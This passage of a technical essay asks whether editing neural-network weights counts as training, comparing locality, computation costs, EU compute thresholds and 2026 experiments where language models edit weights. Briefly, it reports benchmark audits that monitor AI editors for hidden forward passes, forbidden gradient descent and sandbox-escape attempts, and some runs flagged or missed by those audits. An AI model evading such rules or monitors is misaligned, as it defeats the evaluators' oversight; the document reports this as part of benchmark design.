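*Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that after 100 sequential medical edits with MEMIT, LLaMA models scored 0.0 on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after the same number of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B one at a time. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed by about 2,000 edits, with sharp drops in success on the edited facts and in general language ability.

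Liu and colleagues trace this to the growth of the weights. MEMIT computes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, so in the worst case the norm of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit takes earlier edits into account, which reduces the worst case to logarithmic growth. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They find that general abilities depend on the strongest components of the original matrices, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these components. Their remedy protects the components, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits.

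Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy, similar to the joint solution for the two facts above. After each new edit, their method updates the matrix to the weights that solving for all the edits together would have given, which keeps the norm below a fixed limit. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer 91.3% of the time. It scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But its locality score on CounterFact was only 8.8%, down from 11.3%. An unedited model might not score 100% on this measure either, so it's hard to say how much of the shortfall the edits caused. Still, a steady benchmark score doesn't establish that an edit left other facts unchanged.

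Changes can also be diffuse without backpropagation. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle, using either evolution strategies or the gradient-based method GRPO. Evolution strategies solved 53.0% of the puzzles and GRPO 56.4%. After 500 steps, the weight change from evolution strategies had a norm about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's and affected far more of the weights. With evolution strategies, the model's score on an older task, choosing plausible continuations of a text, fell by about 10% from its best value. With GRPO, it stayed stable. They measured forgetting on only one small model and one older task, so larger models may fare better.

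### Do edits leave a different kind of change?

Even if the sizes overlap, edits might still make a different kind of change, for example one that is shallower and disappears more easily. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in several language models, fine-tuned the edited models on other tasks, mainly a set of 170,000 commonsense questions, and checked which edits remained.

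Many edits did not survive fine-tuning. In Llama 2, with 1,000 ZsRE facts installed by AlphaEdit, success on the edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA. But the results varied a lot. In GPT-J, success on 1,000 MEMIT edits fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning, and in GPT2-XL the success rate rose slightly.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. The edits produced small shifts that began at the edited layers, while fine-tuning produced larger shifts across more layers, in directions nearly at right angles to those of the edits. The researchers suggest that this is why fine-tuning can overwrite an edit even when that isn't the goal of the training.

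The edits installed particular facts, while the fine-tuning taught a broad set of tasks, so the larger shifts may reflect how much was taught rather than a difference in kind. A fairer test, which Cheng and colleagues don't include, would install the same facts in a second copy of the model by fine-tuning, then give both copies the same later training. Facts learned by fine-tuning can fade too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on one fact at a time, it lost half of the first fifth of those facts.

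Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only some of Llama 2's layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them, but this surprising finding is doubtful. Their scores for all layers, 98.0% and 90.55%, are identical to those they report elsewhere for GPT2-XL after fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. If the comparison used the corresponding scores for Llama 2, 61.0% and 56.9%, the effect would disappear.

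### Where locality puts the six cases

| Case | Change in the weights | Change in other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A: fine-tuning with Adam | From part of one matrix to nearly every weight | Small or large, depending on the data and the weights in training |
| B: closed-form rewrite of a fact | One layer and rank one in ROME, but most entries of the matrix | Usually small for one fact; often severe after thousands in sequence |
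| C: evolution strategies | Nearly every weight | Some loss of an older ability in a small model |
| D: adding another model's fine-tuning difference | Whatever the other model's fine-tuning changed | Depends on the difference and its multiplier |
| E: program that changes 257 weights | Very few entries | Needs testing; the count doesn't settle it |
| F: random bit flip | One weight | Usually negligible |

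Locality correctly excludes F from training, but it can't reliably include A. LocFT-BF runs ordinary gradient descent on examples, yet it would count as an edit under this criterion because it changes one matrix and largely preserves general ability. A closed-form method could count as editing after one fact and as training after ten thousand, even though it did the same calculation each time, and any cut-off between the two would be arbitrary.

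The equivalence claim is false under this criterion, because it would require every improving edit to be diffuse. E is an improving edit that is local in the weights, and a single successful ROME edit is local in behaviour. The 257-weight edit on SCAN installed a rule for combining commands, which is evidence that improving a general skill, and not only changing a fact, can be local in the number of weights changed. TinyLoRA suggests that a broad gain in mathematics may need very few trained numbers, though these alter many weights.

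Someone deciding whether to use an edited model may care more about how local the change in behaviour is than about how the edit was made. But locality is a matter of degree, and it describes the result of an edit rather than the method. Both fine-tuning and closed-form editing can change behaviour locally if done carefully, and either can fail to if done carelessly.

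## Total computation, with the analysis of the network included

Under the computation criterion, a weight edit is equivalent to training if finding it takes about as much computation as a training run with the same effect. The kind of calculation, the use of data and the size of the change don't matter. Of the four criteria, this one is the most directly relevant to DragonGod's question.

Applying the criterion means measuring C_edit / C_train, the ratio from the second section. This requires deciding which training run to use for C_train and which computation to count in C_edit. These choices can change the ratio by a factor of a million or more.

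### Which training run, and which costs

One can measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token (a multiplication and an addition), and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Fine-tuning a network with P weights on T tokens therefore costs about

C_train = 6 × P × T

where T counts a token again every time training returns to it. With 7 billion weights and 1 million tokens, the cost is 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

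Originally training such a network on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations, as much as 2 million of these fine-tuning runs. An edit that takes ten times as much computation as the fine-tuning run would still take only 1/200,000 as much as the original training. Both comparisons appeared in the LessWrong thread. The commenter who doubted that editing was worthwhile compared it with fine-tuning, while DragonGod's figure of tens of millions of dollars was for training a new large model. To decide whether an edit is fine-tuning under another name, the natural comparison is with a fine-tuning run that produces the same behaviour.

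The cost of the edit could include any of these:

- statistics about the network's internal activity, such as ROME's matrix C
- the search for the place to edit
- general tools for interpreting the network
- the calculation of the edit, including failed attempts
- tests of whether the edit worked and what else it changed
- running the editor, if the editor is itself a large network
- training the editor

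Some of these costs recur with every edit, while others arise once per network. If a one-time analysis costs A and serves N edits, and each edit also needs a search costing S and verification costing V, then

C_edit = A/N + S + V

The term A/N is the analysis computation per edit when it is spread over N edits. Editing takes less computation than fine-tuning once N exceeds A / (C_train − S − V). If S + V is larger than C_train, editing takes more computation than fine-tuning however many edits are made.

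Suppose an editor collects statistics on the 7-billion-weight network by running it on 50 million tokens. The forward passes take 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 17 times as many as the fine-tuning run. Even if search and verification took no computation, the editor would have to make about 17 edits, each replacing a separate fine-tuning run, to offset the computation used for the analysis. If search and verification together took 10¹⁶ operations per edit, the editor would have to make 22.

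The number of edits needed depends heavily on how much fine-tuning each one replaces. With the same analysis, and free search and verification, it comes to this:

| Tokens that fine-tuning would need | Operations for fine-tuning | Edits before the analysis pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | About 17,000 |
| 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 17 |
| 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |

So an analysis that takes a lot of computation makes little sense for correcting one fact, but it could save computation overall for an ability that would otherwise take a long training run, if the editor can find a suitable edit.

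Dividing by N also assumes that the analysis stays valid. Statistics from the original network describe the edited one less accurately as edits accumulate. An AI that kept improving itself might have to repeat much of the analysis for each new version, in which case N would stay small.

### The cost of editing 10,000 facts

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports times for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the 6-billion-weight model. The edit score and fluency in this table are the CounterFact measures from the last section. The unedited model had an edit score of 22.4 and a fluency of 622.

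| Method | Total time | Time per edit | Edit score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 23.1 | 618 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 29 minutes | 0.17 seconds | 67.6 | 294 |
| MEMIT | 7.4 hours | 2.7 seconds | 85.8 | 620 |
| ROME | 12.3 hours | 4.4 seconds | 50.3 | 590 |

MEMIT took almost 16 times as long as fine-tuning. Finding the target vectors by gradient descent took 6.5 of its 7.4 hours, or about 2.4 seconds per fact. This search is the term S, and it alone took longer than fine-tuning, which needed 0.17 seconds per fact. By these times, MEMIT would take longer than fine-tuning no matter how many edits shared the analysis. Even if all the target vectors were computed in advance, the remaining 0.9 hours of calculation would be nearly twice as long as fine-tuning took.

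However, these runs didn't have the same effect. The fine-tuned model adopted the new facts but could no longer write normal text, as its fluency score shows. The fine-tuning run on GPT-J that matched MEMIT's edit score, described in the last section, needed paraphrases and, for each edit, 20 facts to preserve. If time grows in proportion to the number of examples, 20 extra examples per edit would turn 29 minutes into about ten hours, which is longer than MEMIT took. The true figure could be quite different, because the two fine-tuning runs used different settings. Still, this rough estimate shows that either method could be faster when the edited models have to be equally good.

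MEND, by contrast, was by far the fastest method, but 10,000 simultaneous edits left the model almost unchanged. Its time of 98 seconds also excludes the training of its editor network, which the experimenters took ready-made from earlier work.

Running time is an imperfect measure of computation. The MEMIT program computed its target vectors one at a time, but *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* points out that these calculations are independent, so they could be run in parallel. That would greatly shorten the running time without much reducing the number of operations. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J but 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, and attributes the difference to the use of 16-bit numbers for LLaMA.

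The breakdown for MEMIT doesn't list the search for the right layers, but we can estimate how much computation that search took. The experimenters took 501 true statements and repeated ROME's procedure of adding noise and restoring internal values. They restored three kinds of value, at every layer and token, and averaged over 10 samples of noise. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a statement of 10 tokens would need 3 × 28 × 10 × 10 = 8,400 forward passes. At that length, all 501 statements would need about 4.2 million passes and 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, as much computation as 14 fine-tuning runs of a million tokens each on the same model. A program that reused partial results would need less.

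The statistics came from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Collecting them took about 10¹⁵ operations if each sample is a single token, or 6 × 10¹⁷ if each is a passage of 500 tokens, which makes 50 million tokens in total, as in the worked example. The layer search and the collection of statistics are each done only once. Spread over 10,000 edits, even the larger estimates come to about 10¹⁴ operations per edit, roughly as many as fine-tuning GPT-J on 3,000 tokens takes.

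### The cost of general interpretability tools

Someone who wants to change more than a fact may need to know much more about the network. One popular tool for studying it is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as idioms or French words.

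In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-weight models and a few layers of the 27-billion-weight model. Each autoencoder trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations for its training and over 6.3 × 10²² for the project. *Gemma Scope* also gives the project's computation as about 15% of that used to train the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, leaving out the computation used to generate training targets with a larger model.

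Fine-tuning a 9-billion-weight model on a million tokens takes 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the tools took as much computation as about 1.2 million such runs. An editor might need only one autoencoder, for one layer. The release contains over 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions that differ in how many directions they use at once. The average one therefore took about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is still as much computation as nearly 600 fine-tuning runs.

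Lieberum and colleagues reduced the computation by saving about 20 pebibytes of internal vectors to disk, so that many autoencoders could learn from the same forward passes. They calculated that storing the vectors for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers all sizes of Gemma 3 and needed about 110 petabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

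It's unclear how much of this computation to count toward an edit. The tools are free to download, so an outsider can use them without training them. They were also a research project with many uses besides editing. A company that had to build such tools for a new model just to edit it would have to do all of that computation for the edit. Many edits don't need these tools. ROME and MEMIT use much simpler statistics, and an autoencoder may not reveal a useful edit.

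### Comparisons at equal budgets

Yao measured computation more systematically, in forward-pass equivalents, using the fixed program that computes edits from forward passes. A forward pass on one example counts as 1 and a backward pass as 2, so a gradient step counts as 3 per example, consistent with the factor of 6 in the formula for C_train.

This unit leaves out the arithmetic between forward passes, which can be substantial. Marasini and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed WeightBench. They wanted to stop language models from secretly running the networks they were editing, but found that a simple cap on operations wouldn't work. Splitting a weight matrix into components of different strength, as LASER does, is legitimate analysis but often takes more operations than a forward pass. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes several times 4,096³ (6.9 × 10¹⁰) operations,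 while a forward pass of a 7-billion-weight network on one token takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁰. WeightBench therefore monitors the arithmetic to detect hidden forward passes, and counts only permitted passes and tests against an editor's budget. Using the whole budget lowers the score by 10%. Yao deals with the same problem by also reporting peak memory and running time, including the time to solve equations.

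Closed-form edits did much better than MeZO, the gradient-free method, in direct comparisons. In one, Yao flipped bits in a vision network with 87 million weights, reducing its accuracy from 98.3% to 6.7%. Shrinking the abnormally large weights and then solving for a new output layer raised accuracy to 82.2%. MeZO used 1,536 forward-pass equivalents and left it at 6.1%. In another comparison, a language model with 4 billion weights solved 21.9% of GSM8K problems within a limit of about 1,000 tokens. A forward-only edit that stopped it from reasoning too long raised this to 66.4%, while MeZO with the same budget scored 21.1%.

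The comparison may have given MeZO too few steps. Malladi and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps, and a budget sized for a single calculation runs out long before that. The tasks also suited the fixed program, which has a separate operation for each of several known faults. The results support the view that a good diagnosis can replace a long search, but they don't show how much computation the diagnosis would take for an unfamiliar problem.

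Gradient descent is a stronger baseline. On the vision network, Yao compared a closed-form solution for the output layer with gradient descent on the same layer. The closed-form edit reached its best accuracy after 256 forward-pass equivalents. Gradient descent caught up at around 4,096, or about 1,365 examples at 3 forward-pass equivalents each. So for this edit, C_edit / C_train was about one sixteenth, not counting the time to solve the equation.

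When new classes of picture arrived in four stages, the gap in computation was even larger. The closed-form edit used 1,250 forward-pass equivalents and reached 96.4% accuracy on all 50 classes. Gradient descent on the output layer used 112,500 and reached 91.0%, partly because it trained on one stage after another, which makes a network forget, as it does with facts. A much simpler method, which assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average vector, also used 1,250 and reached 97.0%.

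Running times are more mixed. On the vision network, the closed-form edit took 74 milliseconds, and five steps of full fine-tuning took 994. On a language model with 8 billion weights, the edit took 1,015 milliseconds, and five steps with a LoRA adapter took 811. Five steps is an arbitrary amount of training, so neither comparison measures how long fine-tuning would take to reach the same accuracy. Still, the edit's speed advantage evidently doesn't necessarily carry over to large models.

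Using a language model as the editor adds its own computation to the total. In one of Yao's tests, a 27-billion-weight model used about 2,200 tokens per attempt to repair a network with 50,000 weights. Generating those tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, enough to train the small network on 400 million examples. The editor's computation dominates the total when the target network is small, but it could be negligible for a target with billions of weights.

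Analysis can also reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning. Yao damaged the vision network and showed it pictures with simulated frost. Fifty steps of LoRA training across all layers left it at 15.3% accuracy. Repairing the damage without gradients brought it to 85.3%, and adding a LoRA adapter only at the damaged layer brought it to 88.1%, with about a tenth as many trainable weights as the full adapter. A fair comparison would therefore use the fine-tuning run with the least total computation that anyone can find, including any analysis that helps.

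### When no budget is enough

Some edits can't match fine-tuning however much computation they use. Yao's proof, mentioned in the gradients section, shows that a change to one layer can't separate two inputs that arrive there as the same vector. The full result covers any linear edit to a layer when the earlier layers stay fixed. Across a set of inputs, the values at each position in the vector reaching the layer form a column. Each output of the layer can only be a weighted sum of these columns plus a constant. Any part of the desired output outside the span of the columns, meaning the set of all such sums, remains as error.

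For example, take two numbers that can each be 1 or −1, and ask for their product. The four possible inputs give these columns:

| First number | Second number | Constant | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is orthogonal to each of the others, since its entrywise product with any of them sums to zero. The best weighted sum is therefore zero for every input, which is no better than guessing. An earlier layer would have to compute the product before the last layer could use it.

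Yao tested this with pictures whose label depended on a similar combination of three distant patches. ResNet-18, an image network that averages over patches before its output layer, scored 49.1% after a closed-form edit and 100% after full fine-tuning. A vision transformer, which mixes information from all the patches through attention, scored 100% after either method. The transformer apparently already computed the useful combination, so the edit only had to read it out. Something similar may explain the results of a test with 16 invented entities, in which the model answered none of the rephrased questions after the closed-form edit and 43.8% after LoRA.

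Another of Yao's examples is less convincing. Yao added noise to every layer of the vision network, after which LoRA reached 70.3% and the closed-form edit 48.2%. Yao counts this as a case where gradients are needed, but the noisy network scored 85.5% before either method changed it, so both made it worse. With more noise, the closed-form edit scored higher than LoRA, by 13 percentage points at first (19.7% against 6.7%) and by less than one point at the two highest noise levels.

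The proof shows that C_edit may be infinite for one kind of edit and small for another, but it doesn't cover weight editing in general. A claim about computation therefore has to specify which edits the editor may use.

### The one-third threshold in Europe

European regulators already use computation to decide when a modified model counts as new. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and European Commission guidelines (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third as much training computation as the original model did. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below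 this threshold.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Freshfields explains that these numbers are a fallback, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the general thresholds.

The threshold is set relative to the computation used in the original training. For the 7-billion-weight network with 2 trillion training tokens, it is 2.8 × 10²² operations, equivalent to about 670,000 fine-tuning runs of a million tokens each. Collecting the statistics from 50 million tokens takes far less. Even if the entire Gemma Scope project were counted toward a single edit of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, it would add 15% of the original training computation, less than half of the threshold.

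The choice of which computation to count would matter only for a very large editing project. The guidelines' annex gives two ways to estimate training computation, one based on hardware and one on the network's architecture. The hardware method would presumably start from the chips and how long they ran, which could capture the analysis behind an edit. An architecture-based formula like 6 × P × T would give zero for a closed-form edit, because T, the number of training tokens, is zero. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation for all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. That could be read broadly to cover the statistics and the search for an edit, though a narrow reading of "training compute" covers neither.

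Only outside modifiers can cross the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that further development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, outside modifiers who cross the threshold generally have duties only for the modification, but those who cross it with a systemic-risk model take on all the duties for such models.

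Computation is a convenient proxy for a regulator because companies can often estimate it without anyone testing the model, but it's a poor guide to what a small change does. LASER's large gain on the biographies required scoring only a few hundred candidates. An edit or fine-tuning run that took little computation would stay far below the threshold even if it added a dangerous ability. The rule at least treats the two methods alike, whereas California's SB 1047 might have treated them differently.

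### The six cases under this criterion

| Case | Cost of the last step | What a fuller bill adds |
|---|---|---|
| A: fine-tuning with Adam | 6 operations per weight and token | Failed runs and the search for good settings |
| B: closed-form rewrite of a fact | About 4 seconds per fact for ROME on GPT-J | Statistics and the search for the layer |
| C: evolution strategies | A forward pass per candidate and example | Usually many rounds of candidates |
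| D: adding another model's fine-tuning difference | One addition per weight | The other model's fine-tuning |
| E: program that changes 257 weights | Almost nothing | The language model's session, tests and failed attempts |
| F: random bit flip | Nothing | Nothing |

The criterion excludes F and, by construction, includes A. The classification of the other cases depends on which computation is counted. In D, adding the difference to a 7-billion-weight network takes 7 × 10⁹ operations, half as many as a forward pass on one token. If the total includes the fine-tuning that produced the difference, D takes at least as much computation as A. If that total is divided among ten thousand people who download the same difference, each person's share is tiny again.

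The choice of how much analysis to count can easily decide the result in advance. Suppose the editor in E is a language model that took 10²⁵ operations to train. If all of that training counts toward one edit, the edit takes as much computation as 240 million fine-tuning runs of a million tokens each on a 7-billion-weight network, and the claim that it is equivalent to fine-tuning seems far too weak. If none of the analysis counts, the edit consists only of writing 257 numbers, and by that standard almost any edit seems to take almost no computation.

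A more useful rule is to count computation only if choosing fine-tuning would have avoided it. This excludes the network's original training, because both methods start from the trained network. It also excludes the general training of a language model that already exists for other purposes, but running that model still counts. Training MEND's editor counts too, since the editor has no other use, though that computation can be divided among all the edits it makes. The same rule applies to fine-tuning, whose total should include collecting examples and failed runs.

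Under this rule, the claim that editing needs as much computation as training can be measured, and the results vary. Going by the published times, MEMIT was slower than a fine-tuning run that damaged the model, but it might have been faster than one that didn't. Yao's output-layer edit needed about a sixteenth of the passes that gradient descent did. Neither result supports a general law, and both concern changes that fine-tuning can make with fairly little computation. For self-improvement, it matters more whether editing can replace a long training run, because a single edit could then save enough computation to offset even a demanding analysis of the network.

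## Experiments in which language models edit weights and training is forbidden

On 2 November 2026, MIT researchers Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published a blog post about what they called weight-space programming. Oksanen (2026) credits them with the term in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*. By his definition, the language model works from a description in ordinary language "instead of an optimiser or gradient descent". This excludes training, so anyone who tests the idea must first decide what counts as training. The model usually works in a Python environment, where it could easily write a training loop unless prevented.

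The best-known edit in the post, which raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, is hard to classify. IT之家 reports that the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeated itself until it reached a limit of 32,768 tokens, as it did in 85 of the first 96 answers. GPT-6 Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 wrote into the model's internal vectors, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Astra used no gradients, but it had practice problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. Skianis and Likas put the number of problems in the thousands. The edit therefore probably counts as training under the data criterion, though not under the gradient criterion.

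The large gain also depended on the first model's tendency to get stuck in loops. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely got stuck, it raised the model's score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability a model already has, but can't necessarily create an ability it lacks.

Several groups followed up within the month. Their papers are preprints that other researchers have had little time to check, and many of the results come from one or a few sessions. But each group had to write down a rule against training, and the rules differ.

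### Four rules against training

Li and colleagues have the strictest rule about how labels may influence an edit. In their WeightCode experiments, the editor was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5. It was not allowed to use:

- gradients of an objective based on the network's outputs, including backpropagation written by hand
- finite differences of such an objective
- equation solvers whose targets come from labels
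- repeated updates driven by labels

The language model could run the network, collect statistics, split matrices into components, switch off single units to see what changed, and solve equations that involved no labels. It could use labels to choose between finished edits, but not to set the values inside them.

In the two-weight network, dividing 10 by 2 to get w₂ = 5 breaks the rule because the 10 comes from a labelled example. An editor that writes down 3, 4, 5 and 6, runs the network with each and keeps the best would get the same weight without breaking the rule. The rule relies on the difference between fitting and selection, which is a matter of degree, and the limit of 8 scored candidates restricts how much selection the editor can do.

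There are also exceptions. A program may search for the overall strength of its edit, as long as the search uses only the change in outputs on ordinary inputs and no labels. It may also set some constants in one step from the network's own output scores. Each time it runs, it may choose among settings by their accuracy on the labelled examples, which Li and colleagues don't count toward the limit of 8. One program chose among eight configurations this way.

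Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "weight-space programming" more loosely for their method in *WeightLoop*, and three of the same names appear on the WeightCode paper. Their programs use new measurements to estimate corrections to a scientific prediction model, check the corrections and save the ones that help. In a weather test, changing four constants reduced the root mean squared error by 13.28%. Estimating a correction from measured errors means fitting to labelled data, so WeightCode's rule would probably forbid it.

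Skianis and Likas's software rejects code that turns on gradients, calls an optimiser or contains a training loop. This doesn't seem to exclude solving an equation once for a labelled target, so the division would be allowed. They also let the editor run the network at most 50 times, on up to 64 sequences at a time. MeZO uses two passes per step, so it could make only 25 steps within that limit, and a disguised training loop would make little progress.

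The benchmark in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) lets language models edit image classifiers only through a fixed set of commands, with a budget of 20 forward probes, 30 reads and 8 edits. Ropinski and Kranz ruled out training because, they explain, an editor that could train the network would just be a gradient-based editor. They also wanted to stop the editor from copying the network and training the copy elsewhere. Each read returns at most 512 values, so 30 reads return at most 15,360, which is a quarter of the output layer of their ResNet-50 and a tiny fraction of the whole network.

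Marasini and colleagues, who built WeightBench, wanted edits to come from analysing the weights rather than from trial and error. Their audit checks for 28 kinds of violation, including attempted gradient descent and attempts to escape the sandbox. A flagged run scores zero until a human reviews it. The audit flagged 39 of 312 runs, and nobody had reviewed any of them when the results came out, so it's unclear how many of the editors had tried to train anything.

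WeightCode's automatic audit missed the three sessions that used finite differences, because it checked for finite differences of label-based scores and these sessions had measured quantities that involved no labels.

All four rules combine several criteria:

| Study | Gradients | Data | Locality | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightCode | No gradients or finite differences of output objectives | Labels may select an edit but not set its values | At most 20% of weights; at most 0.5% of old inputs lost on image tasks | 8 checks; usually 90 to 120 minutes |
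| Skianis and Likas | No gradients, optimisers or training loops | 16 examples | No limit, but the editor knows that they will measure damage | 50 executions |
| Ulm benchmark | No access to gradients | 5 or 8 labelled images, and 64 whose predictions should stay the same | At most 65,536 weights per edit; side effects lower the score | 20 probes, 30 reads, 8 edits |
| WeightBench | Flags gradient descent | Depends on the task; sometimes none | A budget for the number or rank of changes; damage lowers the score | Metered forward passes; none allowed in some tasks |

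An edit that follows one of these rules can break another. For instance, Yao's closed-form solutions for an output layer count as weight-space programming by Yao's standard, but WeightCode's standard excludes them because they use labelled targets.

### What WeightCode's programs did

The edit on SCAN changed 257 weights in total. The network represents each command word as a list of 128 numbers. The program replaced the list for "jump" with the average of the lists for "walk", "look" and "run", so that the network would combine "jump" with other words as it already combined those three. The program then changed another 128 weights and one constant in the output layer, so that the network would produce the action for jumping.

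Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the edit separately. The network got none of the new combinations right with only the change to the input list, 26.9% with only the change to the output layer, and 99.8% with both. So the network could already combine commands, and the edit connected a new word to that ability. Training on commands generated from the grammar did about as well.

On a harder SCAN test, the network had been trained on "around" only with "left" and had to handle "around right". A program that changed 25,056 weights raised accuracy from 17.6% to 89.6%, while training on generated commands reached 100%. Some of the generated commands were also in the test set, which gave training an advantage. But the rule determines the answer to every command, and the editor could also check its work against answers it derived from the rule.

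The editor's clearest advantage over fine-tuning came when it had only a few examples. In BabyAI, a simulated room with objects, Li and colleagues gave the editor 8 demonstrations of picking up an object, which the network had never done. The edited network succeeded in 98.4% of new episodes. A network trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in at most 1.1% if it also had to keep its old ability to walk to an object.

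For pictures, Li and colleagues compared the programs with eight fine-tuning methods, including full fine-tuning, LoRA and training only the last layer, for making a classifier cope with noisy or low-contrast pictures. Every method received 64 labelled damaged pictures, most methods also received 64 clean ones, and each was allowed 8 configurations. The table shows the net gain in percentage points, which is the gain on damaged pictures plus the change (usually a small loss) on clean ones. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

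| Network and task | Program | Best fine-tuning within the loss limit | Best fine-tuning without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, noise | 32.79 | 22.78 | 29.11 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, low contrast | 16.51 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, noise | 35.23 | 9.47 | 30.18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, low contrast | 21.28 | 10.01 | 26.70 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, noise | 10.47 and 17.62 | 8.67 | Not tested |
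| ResNet-18, ImageNet, low contrast | 8.84 and 14.26 | 3.38 | Not tested |

The two numbers for ImageNet come from separate sessions. Sessions on the vision transformer varied even more. Three sessions on the same network with the same noise gave net gains of 32.79, 12.20 and 30.83, and the second was well below fine-tuning. Of ten sessions on three versions of the transformer, eight beat the best fine-tuning result on their network, and five met the stricter standard that Li and colleagues had set beforehand.

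### How much of the lead comes from the loss limit

Li and colleagues accepted an edit only if its net loss was at most 20 of 4,000 clean pictures (0.5%). This limit requires edits to be local in behaviour, and it strongly affects the comparison. Relaxing it to 2 percentage points lets fine-tuning overtake the program by 0.78 points for noise on the vision transformer and by 4.95 points for low contrast on the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. With no limit, fine-tuning still loses most of the comparisons in the table, but often by much less.

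More labelled pictures also help fine-tuning. On the vision transformer, full fine-tuning needed 4,096 labelled noisy pictures and as many clean ones to match, within the limit, what the program did with 64 of each. With 64 to 1,024 noisy pictures, it already improved accuracy on noise by 30.7 to 38.9 points, about as much as the program or more, but it lost too much accuracy on clean pictures. The extra examples seem to have been needed mainly to protect what the network could already do, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning preserves the behaviour its data covers.

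A strict limit on damage is reasonable if someone wants to add an ability to a network that is already in use. But the result then shows only that, with few examples and little tolerance for damage, these programs usually did better than the fine-tuning methods Li and colleagues tried, not that editing beats fine-tuning in general.

The program's advantage on noise comes from the values it sets as well as its choice of weights. Li and colleagues took the 3,846 weights that the program had changed, reset them to their old values and trained only those by gradient descent. The net gain was 3.60 points, compared with 31.75 for the program on the same test pictures. When they started training from the program's values, the gain was 33.35. So gradient descent could improve the program's solution slightly but couldn't find it from 128 pictures, even when training was limited to the same weights.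 For low contrast, training gained 0.72 points from the old values and 18.00 from the program's values, which had gained 17.98 without training.

The program also needed details of the particular network. In another pair of sessions, Li and colleagues gave the editor the layout of the network, the examples and the checks, but no weight values or outputs. The net gain fell from 31.75 to 10.78 for noise and from 17.98 to 11.18 for low contrast. These are single sessions, and results vary enough between sessions that the exact numbers are only a rough guide, but general knowledge of how to handle noise was apparently not enough.

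The programs did worse on two tasks where the network had no suitable ability to build on. In one, a program added a new symbol-replacing operation to a small network, which performed the operation almost perfectly when it was used alone. When the task combined the new operation with an old one, the edited network was right 5.95% of the time, while training on examples generated from the same rule reached 100%. In the other task, a program added five classes to an image classifier and recognised 17.20% of the new pictures, compared with 21.70% for a simple method that represents each new class by the average of its examples. The result with Gemma 3 270M was similar, although none of these cases proves that a better edit doesn't exist.

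### What a session costs

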